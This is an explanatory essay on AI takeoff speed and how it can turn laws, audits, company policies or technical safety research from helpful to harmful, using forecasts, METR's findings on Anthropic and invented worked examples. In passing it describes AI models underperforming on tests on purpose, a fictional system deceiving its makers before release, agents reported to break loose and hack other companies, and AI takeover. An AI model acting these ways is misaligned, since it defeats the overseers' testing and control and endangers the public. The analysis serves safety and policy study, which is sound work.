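# How takeoff speed decides whether AI safety measures help or harm

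## What takeoff speed is and how it can reverse a measure's effect

In writing about advanced AI, takeoff is the period when AI systems go from roughly matching skilled humans at AI research to far surpassing them, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Forecasts range from days to decades, and the difference matters because most safety measures need time to work. A legislature has to pass a law before a regulator can hire anyone to enforce it, and a research result helps only once engineers build it into the next model. A measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe if AI advances over ten years may do nothing if the same advance takes ten months, and in some conditions it may raise the risk.

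Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are about when takeoff begins. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do), suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) very soon, but expect it to change the world very slowly. She supposes that sometime in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics. On the classic fast view, automated AI research then produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI soon invents technology that would have taken humans centuries. On the view she calls slow, AI also improves AI, but the loop has to wait for machines to automate the physical side of the industry,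 so the transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat quicker research. All of these people can agree on 2028 and still disagree about whether to slow AI down. Views on speed and timing do tend to be correlated, since someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later.

### How forecasters measure it

The classic definition of takeoff speed, which Cotra traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Cotra complains that both endpoints are hard to pin down. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on the economy instead, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year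 interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside historical experience.

These yardsticks can give different results for the same events. An AI company could go from human-level to vastly superhuman systems in half a year while factories and national accounts hardly changed. That takeoff would be fast when measured by capability but would not yet show up in output. Writers also define the labels differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. A nine-month takeoff is therefore fast for them but moderate for Bostrom, so it is safer to give the length than to rely on a label.

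The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most detailed set of milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, and so makes human AI researchers obsolete. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, when the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calls the months from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI the "takeoff period", which is the period for which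 the group has published forecasts.

In the group's simulations, the length of takeoff depends mostly on which of two effects is stronger. Each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ideas first. It also gives the AI better research taste, so the AI gets more out of every experiment. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no new chips, and takeoff can be over in months. If it doesn't, progress fizzles until the company can add more computing power (compute). Better coding alone stops helping much at this stage, because experiments have to wait for a limited supply of chips.

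### How long forecasters expect it to last

In October 2026, according to Gan's account of the model's published forecasts, the median length of takeoff ranged from 9 to 18 months across the forecasts, and the 90th percentile ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The spread within each forecast is as important as the median, because every forecast gives at least a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts longer than 3.6 years, which is enough time for a legislature to pass a law and amend it.

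An earlier forecast shows how much of this is judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran the model with his own parameters and got a 26 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of under three years. He then raised the figures to 30 and 60 percent, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. The period he forecast ends at superintelligence, so it is longer than the takeoff period. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote at the same time that he did not trust the model very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff speeds.

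The group's forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the new figures in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the group's forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. These forecasts are about timelines, but they also bear on takeoff speed, because if both milestones fall in 2027, less than a year separates them. This inference covers only the later part of takeoff, and it relies on forecasts that others find too bold. thezvi, who shares the group's alarm, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

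### What the evidence shows so far

Takeoff has not happened yet, so all the evidence comes from the period leading up to it. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others, more than 20 people in total, published a paper on what would happen if the automation of AI research set off an "intelligence explosion". According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, they mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It would come from a loop in which AI systems take over research work and help build more capable successors, which then speed up the work again. Because a company can run many copies of a system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now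 develop the most advanced models. The group cites Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March. The group also regards the explosion as uncertain, because limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating the last parts of research, or diminishing returns could stop it, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports.

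How strong would the loop have to be? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a condition. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. Higher efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements directly, by making them harder or easier to find, and also by way of more capable AI that helps with the research. The authors express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 percent change in an input. Progress accelerates by itself, with compute and human staff held constant, if

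*direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1.*

As a made-up example, if a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes new improvements arrive 0.4 percent faster directly and another 0.3 percent faster through better AI, the sum is 0.7 and the growth rate falls over time. If the contribution from better AI rises to 0.7, the sum is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. These elasticities can change, so an acceleration may start and then run into a shortage of chips, data or human judgement.

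Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. In the data available in September, engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents came into use, which is too little to sustain acceleration. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the figure has been rising and could soon pass the threshold.

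On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but did not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that they still use the models mainly as assistants.

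A doubled pace does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition holds compute constant and Anthropic's compute kept growing. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also gave very little weight to an informal poll in which employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

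A new technique, rather than a feedback loop, could explain some of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR considered this kind of explanation for Anthropic and, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, concluded that a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

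The sharpest dissent is about what the benchmarks measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied, and the gap was widening. Naam had little Anthropic data, so his evidence and METR's come largely from different companies. Both may be right. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that improves quickly at narrow, checkable research problems and slowly at everything else. In that case, METR's curve could steepen while full takeoff remained some way off.

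Experts have nonetheless come to expect a faster takeoff. Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay was the standard argument for a slow takeoff, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he says that no quantitative model supports such numbers (Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The evidence from 2026 makes a takeoff of about a year a serious possibility but does little to rule out longer ones, so anyone judging a safety measure has to consider the whole range.

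### Safety measures and the harm they can do

Safety measures fall into two broad kinds. In technical safety work, researchers train a model to behave as its developers intend, or study its internal workings to find out why it gives the answers it does. Sociotechnical safety work concerns the institutions around the models, such as laws, audits, technical standards and company commitments. Anthropic has tied one of its commitments to speed, promising to take specific steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor its internal development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez notes that in August 2026 the company judged that it had not reached that point. METR's estimate for October is roughly at that point.

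Either kind of work can backfire, and four harms recur in the debate:

- False reassurance is confidence in safety that exceeds the protection delivered and leads people to take more risk.
- Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense.
- Capability spillover is progress in what AI can do that results from work meant to make it safer.
- Stronger incentives to race arise when safer technology makes speed look less dangerous, so that developers go faster and lose part of the safety gain.

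Capture is a problem for institutions, and spillover is mostly a worry about technical research, but the two categories overlap. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He acknowledged that the redactions were also commercially convenient. If his argument holds, transparency, which is an institutional measure, can also cause spillover.

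### Benefit minus harm

Let *T* be the length of takeoff. Let *B(T)* be the benefit of a measure, counted as the percentage points by which it cuts the probability of catastrophe, and *H(T)* the points it adds through harms like those above. The net effect is

*N(T) = B(T) − H(T),*

and the sign of the measure is positive where this is above zero and negative where it is below.

A measure that is too slow for a fast takeoff may have no effect in one, rather than a harmful one. Suppose a standards committee needs four years to agree on a test and takeoff lasts one. If nobody relied on the test in the meantime, the committee has made no difference to the risk, apart from whatever its members might otherwise have done with their time. A helpful measure becomes harmful if a faster takeoff removes its benefit but leaves enough of its harm, which can happen when the two depend on time in different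 ways. A law may reduce risk only after companies file reports, officials read them and someone orders a change. But it may reassure people from the day it passes, and that reassurance may be just as strong a year later, whether or not the officials have caught up. A measure can also be harmful in a slow takeoff and helpful in a fast one, if its harm takes many years to build up.

In an example with invented numbers, a government requires AI developers to report dangerous capabilities. In a slow takeoff, officials have time to act on the reports, which cuts the probability of catastrophe by 6 points. In a fast takeoff, most reports describe models that the company has already replaced, and the cut is only 1 point. In both cases, the public and the companies' own boards relax somewhat because the rule exists, which adds 2 points. Overall, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4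 points in a slow takeoff and raises it by 1 point in a fast one. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected reduction in points is 4(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 4 − 5*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 80 percent, so the rule is worth having in that range even though it would increase the risk if a fast takeoff occurred.

The answer is sensitive to the size of the harm, which is usually the hardest number to find. With the benefits left as they are:

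| Points added by reassurance | Net effect, slow takeoff | Net effect, fast takeoff | Rule is harmful on balance if a fast takeoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0 | never |
| 2 | +4 | −1 | more than 80% likely |
| 3 | +3 | −2 | more than 60% likely |

What counts as fast depends on the measure. If the reporting rule takes three years to produce its benefits, a two-year takeoff is fast. Before the evidence of 2026, Lifland put the chance of reaching superintelligence in under three years at 60 percent. At that probability, the rule would be comfortably worthwhile with 2 points of false reassurance, but its benefits and harms would be equal with 3. Whether the rule is worthwhile would therefore depend on a single point, which no survey could measure with any precision.

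The harm in the invented example stays constant, but real harms can change with takeoff speed. In Gan's published example, the harm from delay is greater when takeoff is faster. A month's delay gives safety researchers time to learn more, which lowers the danger of every later model, but it also adds a month of exposure to dangerous systems at the current level. In his illustrative calibration, with an 18-month takeoff, the learning cuts cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.108 and the exposure adds 0.026. With a 9-month takeoff, the learning cuts it by almost the same amount, 0.110, but the exposure adds 0.064, because the same total danger falls within half as many months. Delay still helps, but much less. It would do harm if all the danger came from having the systems around, at a constant rate, and none from the pace of improvement, because slowing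 down would then only add exposure.

The framework is also limited when applied to delay. A reporting rule may not change the length of takeoff, but a cap on the pace of development is meant to, so the cap should be judged by comparing total risk at the old length with total risk at the new one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is safer on the whole, but they say technical researchers may reasonably plan for a fast one, where there will be less safety work in total and each extra piece of it counts for more. They add that people choosing a broad strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because their choice may affect how likely one is.

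## The case that institutional safeguards mislead if takeoff is fast

Many people who expect a fast takeoff distrust laws, audits and company safety policies, and some think these can leave the world worse off than having nothing. The best-known group with this outlook is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to instil them, a problem now called alignment. MIRI no longer expects anyone to solve it before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI.

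Buck Shlegeris set out how speed bears on strategy in a 2022 essay, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction). If takeoff is fast, he argued, the danger never looks much more obvious than it already does, so the people who worry about it now will have to do most of the safety research. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems will show many of the same faults first, and industry will put its own staff to work on them. His argument is about who does the work. It takes four further steps to conclude that institutions do harm:

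1. Rules take time. Officials have to write them, hire people who can enforce them, and find out whether they work.
2. Dangerous capabilities may arrive within that time.
3. Meanwhile people see a law, an audit or a company policy and take it as a sign that someone has the matter in hand.
4. Developers and governments therefore take less care than they otherwise would have.

The first three steps can show that a rule is a waste of effort, but the rule does harm only if people actually relax because of it. Much of the writing on this side does not claim that they do. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, for example, argues that pre-deployment tests and export controls fall far short of the threat, which is an argument for doing more.

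### Whether the rules come too late

The claim that institutions are slow has support well outside MIRI. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) concedes some truth to the idea that safety will improve as companies spend more on it, but warns against relying on that alone, because AI develops faster than the institutions that have to adapt to it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that new industries usually take decades of trial and error to learn good risk management. Carmakers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. They argue that society could survive the delay because no car crash could end civilisation.

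Governments can move much faster when they already have the power they need. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could mount cyberattacks. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration responded with an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. When Anthropic then released a scaled-back version, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. All this happened by late June. So the claim about delay is strongest for institutions that don't exist yet.

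Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, think the past year shows how quickly dangerous capabilities can arrive. They say AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July, but that OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July and outsiders learned only in August how serious it had been. They are campaigners describing events that suit their case, and the events came before takeoff. Still, a two-month delay like this one would take up under 2 percent of a ten-year takeoff and more than a fifth of a nine-month one.

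Developers can partly avoid this problem by tying their tests to progress instead of the calendar. OpenAI's 2023 policy promised a new round of tests at least every time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a dangerous ability might appear after a smaller increase. Tests scheduled this way also become more frequent as takeoff speeds up, but people don't interpret the results any faster. If they need six weeks to interpret each round, they have more than four months to spare when effective compute doubles every six months, but when it doubles every month, the next round is due before they have finished the last.

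### Whether anyone relaxes

Collman and colleagues, writing as individuals in a series that MIRI publishes, reviewed the safety policies that five AI companies had in April 2025. They concentrated on those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they thought the strongest. One of their methods was to restore words they thought a company had left out. They inserted "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that a set of precautions was appropriate for its current models, and "we assess to" into Google DeepMind's reference to models that pose severe risks.

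Their edits matter because a test can show what a model can do but cannot rule out that it can do more. A user may find a better way to prompt it, or the model may underperform on purpose. A company that treats the result as the model's upper limit will therefore sound more certain than its evidence allows. Collman and colleagues also found that no policy included a process for estimating the total probability of disaster, whereas NASA often publishes such estimates. They gave Anthropic credit for admitting that it could not fully trust its tests.

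That is good evidence that the policies sounded more confident than they should have, but not that anyone became less careful as a result. Collman and colleagues suspect that a reassuring policy lets a company avoid scrutiny, because an honest estimate of the risk would put off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist at all. This is plausible, but they infer it from the companies' incentives.

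An online exchange among AI safety researchers shows in more detail how reassurance could affect a decision. It grew out of a 2018 conversation between two graduate students about "security mindset", the habit of treating a system as an opponent that will find any gap in the defences. One student thought ordinary testing would be enough if takeoff was slow, because the first AI with a dangerous ability would also be the weakest to have it. That AI would do only minor damage, and engineers could switch it off and write a new test. The other replied that an AI might be trying to pass the tests, and that good tests would then require a security mindset from the start.

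In the later discussion, a third researcher imagined a company called OpenSoft that has built a system the size of a human brain. MIRI warns that the system may be deceiving its makers and may be able to take over the world. OpenSoft's staff answer that sudden jumps are unlikely and that nobody has yet seen a warning shot, meaning an accident serious enough to alert people but small enough to survive. They conclude that any problems will be mild, and they release the system. The student who had defended ordinary testing found this story quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself. He thought the staff would rely less on a theory about takeoff than on the past trend, in which a tenfold increase in scale had never produced anything like the power to take over the world. He also allowed that the high stakes made extra caution worth discussing.

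The release decision in this story rests partly on an expectation of gradual progress. A record without accidents is decent evidence of safety if progress is gradual, but may be little guide to the next system if progress is fast. The story is the closest the debate comes to a worked example of reassurance leading to risk, but it is fictional and includes no regulator or safety policy. To apply it to institutions, we have to assume that OpenSoft's staff would treat a passed audit much as they treat the absence of accidents. They might well do so, but nobody in the exchange tested this.

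Some events of 2026 count against the idea that institutions lull people. MIRI itself notes that, after a series of incidents with rogue AI and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, company heads and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. Company safety policies had been in place for years and did not keep people calm, though the reaction might have been stronger without them. The reaction also followed visible accidents, and people who expect a fast takeoff worry most that there will be no such accidents before the fatal one.

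### How much relaxation would do harm

In the previous section's made-up example, a reporting rule cut the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points in a slow takeoff and 1 point in a fast one. Suppose a full halt to dangerous AI development would cut it by 20 points at either speed, and that the rule can do harm only by making politicians feel they have already acted, which makes a halt less likely. In a fast takeoff, the rule does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than 5 percentage points, since 5 percent of 20 points is 1 point. In a slow takeoff, the threshold is 30 percentage points.

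On these numbers, a little complacency is enough to outweigh the rule's benefit in a fast takeoff, which supports the critics. But if a halt had only a 3 percent chance to begin with, the rule could do at most 0.6 of a point of harm, and it would be worth having even in a fast takeoff. The view that weak safeguards do harm therefore holds only if stronger action was a real possibility. That would have been hard to believe in 2022, but it is easier now that legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed banning superintelligence.

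### Replies from people who want the institutions

One reply is that even a weak regime builds useful capacity. Officials who collect reports learn which companies are building what, the staff become competent, and the law may give someone the power to stop a project. The export controls of 2026 show why that power matters, since the administration could not have acted as quickly if it had first needed a new law. Collman and colleagues, though very critical of company policies, also ask for auditors and regulators who can recognise a bad safety plan and halt research until the company fixes it. Those people will need training before the emergency, and a modest reporting regime is one way to provide it. The reply is weaker if the regime includes no power to stop anything, because its staff could then monitor projects but not halt them.

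Another reply is that speed matters less to strategy than Shlegeris supposed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepted his description of the two worlds but disputed what it implied for strategy. Another participant in the debate over takeoff speeds argued that if the necessary research takes a year longer than takeoff, the outcome is bad however long takeoff lasts. Adding researchers may not help, because arguments take time to refine and people take time to accept them. When a commenter guessed that biased algorithms had become a consensus concern in AI policy within about five years, this participant replied that five years had not been enough, because the field still had few established practices for dealing with them. If he is right, institutions could also fail and give false reassurance in a slow takeoff.

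Others think a few extra years would help a great deal. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's case, one commenter personally estimated that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before those became obviously superintelligent. The participants could then put their effort into improving the odds within such a window or into bringing about a pause.

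### Preparing in advance or calling a halt

People who expect a fast takeoff have drawn two different conclusions. One is to do the technical work now, while there is time. The usual objection is that early work is worth less. In the conversation about security mindset, the student who favoured ordinary testing estimated how much less for one suspected problem, that a trained model might pursue goals its designers never intended. He thought work on it today was worth only 10 to 20 percent as much as the same work done after someone had a concrete example. That is a good reason to wait if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff the example may come too late to use, leaving only the early work. The other student thought that research on the mathematical foundations of AI might be finished in time.

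MIRI spent years on that kind of research, but by 2020 its leaders doubted that it would succeed in time. In 2023 the organisation turned much of its effort to public communication, and in 2025 it announced a research agenda for an "Off Switch". It now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. Its draft treaty is narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe AI. Scher (2025) also presented a treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describing an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research.

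Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban confined to superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act before another warning shot, and in September he rejected company heads' calls to "pace" development. He wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree. In July they told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they wanted to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, to give society time to prepare. Miotti is right only if people would learn nothing useful in the extra years. In Gan's calibration, what researchers learned during a delay outweighed the added exposure to danger, even in a nine-month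 takeoff.

A halt is an institution too, so the four-step argument applies to it. Governments would have to negotiate the treaty, staff the monitoring body and find out whether it could catch cheats. Scher acknowledges that it would be hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. A treaty that failed to catch cheats would be a bad case of false reassurance, because some countries would have stopped in the belief that all had. MIRI has published work on how governments could verify one another's compliance. It also keeps a memo, last updated in October 2026, of Chinese statements that favour international cooperation on AI.

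Unlike a reporting rule, a halt would give every other safeguard more time to work, provided it was in force before takeoff began. If takeoff lasts about a year, as the median forecasts suggest, governments would have to do nearly all the negotiating beforehand. The case for a halt therefore depends on when takeoff begins as well as how fast it is. A government that expects a fast takeoff in ten years has time to negotiate a treaty and test it, but one that expects it next year would have to rely mostly on powers it already has.

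## The case that technical safety research can do net harm

Some critics think technical safety research can raise the risk of catastrophe too, though people who distrust laws and audits often put their hopes in it. Their most familiar complaint is capability spillover, where safety research helps someone build a stronger model. Two other arguments would hold even without any spillover. They concern which companies use the research and what a company does once a system looks safe enough to release.

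### Uneven adoption

Where no law requires companies to use safety research, it is optional. A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, builds an argument on this fact ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Cautious companies adopt the new methods and slow down, reckless ones ignore them, and before long a reckless company leads the field. The author relies on four premises:

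- A company with more capable AI improves it faster than a company with less capable AI.
- Companies with higher safety standards develop AI more slowly.
- A reckless company is more likely than a cautious one to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones.

The author thinks the world now has strong research and weak policy, and considers this worse than having little of either. With little research, cautious companies would run only their own modest checks and would stay close enough to the leading companies that a lucky breakthrough could put them ahead.

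Whether the research does net harm depends on how much ground it makes a cautious company lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to build the first dangerously capable system. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the cautious one gets there first and 30 percent if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 20 percent. New research then lets the cautious company halve its risk to 5 percent but slows it down. Overall risk rises only if the cautious company's chance of getting there first drops below 40 percent. If the reckless company also adopts a little of the research, cutting its own risk to 27 percent, that threshold falls to about 32 percent. The author accepts that even the worst companies might adopt something, but expects financial pressure to discourage it.

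The premise about reckless companies is close to true by definition. The premise that a lead grows by itself is less certain. More capable models attract investment and help more with research, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September that this help was still too small for self-sustaining acceleration. The author also concedes that the top companies have similar capabilities today, even though some have long been more careful than others. This counts against the argument, though a gap could open once AI does more of the research.

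The author calls the claim that safety methods slow their adopters "perhaps the weakest" of the four. Safety tests use computing power, and a company whose model fails one has to trace the fault and retrain. Investors may prefer a company that spends more on capability. Cautious companies may also refuse lucrative contracts. The author cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense and the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, which keeps federal contractors from using its products. But that loss resulted from Anthropic's principles about how customers use its models, and would have happened without any new technical research.

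*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, discusses two safety goals. Stopping users from tricking models into helping with chemical and biological weapons proved achievable, though it took work from many teams and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. The employee sees no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years unless Anthropic pauses development, potentially for years, or puts security so far ahead of everything else that the effect is similar. The safeguards that would slow a company most are therefore largely a matter of computer security, which most technical safety researchers do not work on.

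Adoption has also been less uneven than the author expects, at least in published commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to the one Anthropic published in 2023, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and the Anthropic employee expects that a company with little real interest in safety would drop its commitments once they began to hurt it.

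Cautious companies may drop safety measures too. METR warned in 2023 that safety policies could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the same point about a company pausing alone: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore no longer commits to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do.

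This leaves a fairly narrow range of methods whose uneven adoption does harm. Methods that take little time or money can spread without slowing anyone much, and even cautious companies won't adopt the most demanding ones unless their competitors do too. The methods to worry about slow a company enough that it loses ground, but not so much that a cautious company refuses them. Long tests before each release may be an example.

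Takeoff speed probably affects which safety methods a company can use without losing its lead, though this is an inference. Rivals improve more during a six-week test when takeoff is fast, so a company that runs the test might easily keep its lead in a slow takeoff but lose it in a fast one.

### The release threshold

A company has two selfish reasons to hold back a dangerous system. Customers won't buy a household robot that sometimes injures children, and the company's own staff don't want to die. But the company collects the profits from a release while everyone shares the danger, so it will tend to accept more risk than society should. Safety research may therefore cause a release that should not happen, by bringing the risk just below the company's limit while leaving it far above society's.

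Suppose a company will release any system with less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whereas society should accept no more than 1 percent. (These numbers are also invented.) The company is holding back a system with a 15 percent risk. Research then cuts the system's risk to 9 percent, so the company releases it. If nobody else would have released anything similar, the research has raised the risk to society from zero to 9 percent.

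However, a rival might have released the 15 percent system. Let *q* be the probability that this happens if the company holds back. The risk is then 15*q* percent without the research and 9 percent with it, so the research does harm when

*15q < 9, or q < 0.6.*

| Probability that a rival releases (*q*) | Risk without the research | Risk with it | Effect of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 9% | 6 points worse |
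| 0.6 | 9% | 9% | none |
| 0.9 | 13.5% | 9% | 4.5 points better |

The 0.6 figure holds only if the company never releases a system it has held back. If the company would have kept working on the system and eventually released it at a 4 percent risk, the research does harm only when *q* is below about 0.45. Research can also do harm only if it brings a system's risk from above the company's limit to below it. A cut from 9 percent to 5 percent just makes the release safer, because the company would have released the system anyway, and a cut from 15 percent to 11 percent doesn't change the company's decision to hold the system back.

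The example assumes the company knows the true risk. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) applies the argument to problems that decision-makers fail to see. Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow a release until it is solved. An illegible problem is so obscure that they may allow the release anyway. He thinks solving legible problems has low or even negative value, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. If research in the example cut the apparent risk from 15 percent to 9 percent but the true risk only to 14 percent, it would do harm whenever *q* was below about 0.93.

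Wei Dai concludes that the most valuable work is making obscure problems understandable. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists the problems he has tried to explain, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while constrained by safety. This is close to the uneven-adoption problem.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold a system back even for a problem they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system with a known 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. If they are right, the release-threshold argument fails. A company that would have released the 15 percent system anyway does less damage with the 9 percent one, so the research helps. People who think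 AI companies are thoroughly reckless therefore have less reason to worry about this effect than people who think they are moderately careful.

Wei Dai himself raises a different objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano. Work on today's visible problems may be a prerequisite for solving the obscure ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, may teach researchers skills they will need later. Wei Dai would still ask whether even more obscure problems are safer to work on.

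The effect of safety research also depends on whether systems fail gradually or suddenly. If each improvement in safety makes a failure somewhat less severe, more research helps even when the company releases a system too early. The danger is greatest when a system appears safe at every stage until it is powerful enough to do irreversible damage, because a partial fix then makes the system marketable without making its eventual failure less severe.

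### Safety measures that only postpone a disaster

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue more generally that if an AI disaster is certain and more powerful AI does more damage, a safety measure that delays the first disaster makes it worse. They compare this to a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A bystander should refuse, because the chalk would only let her fall from higher up.

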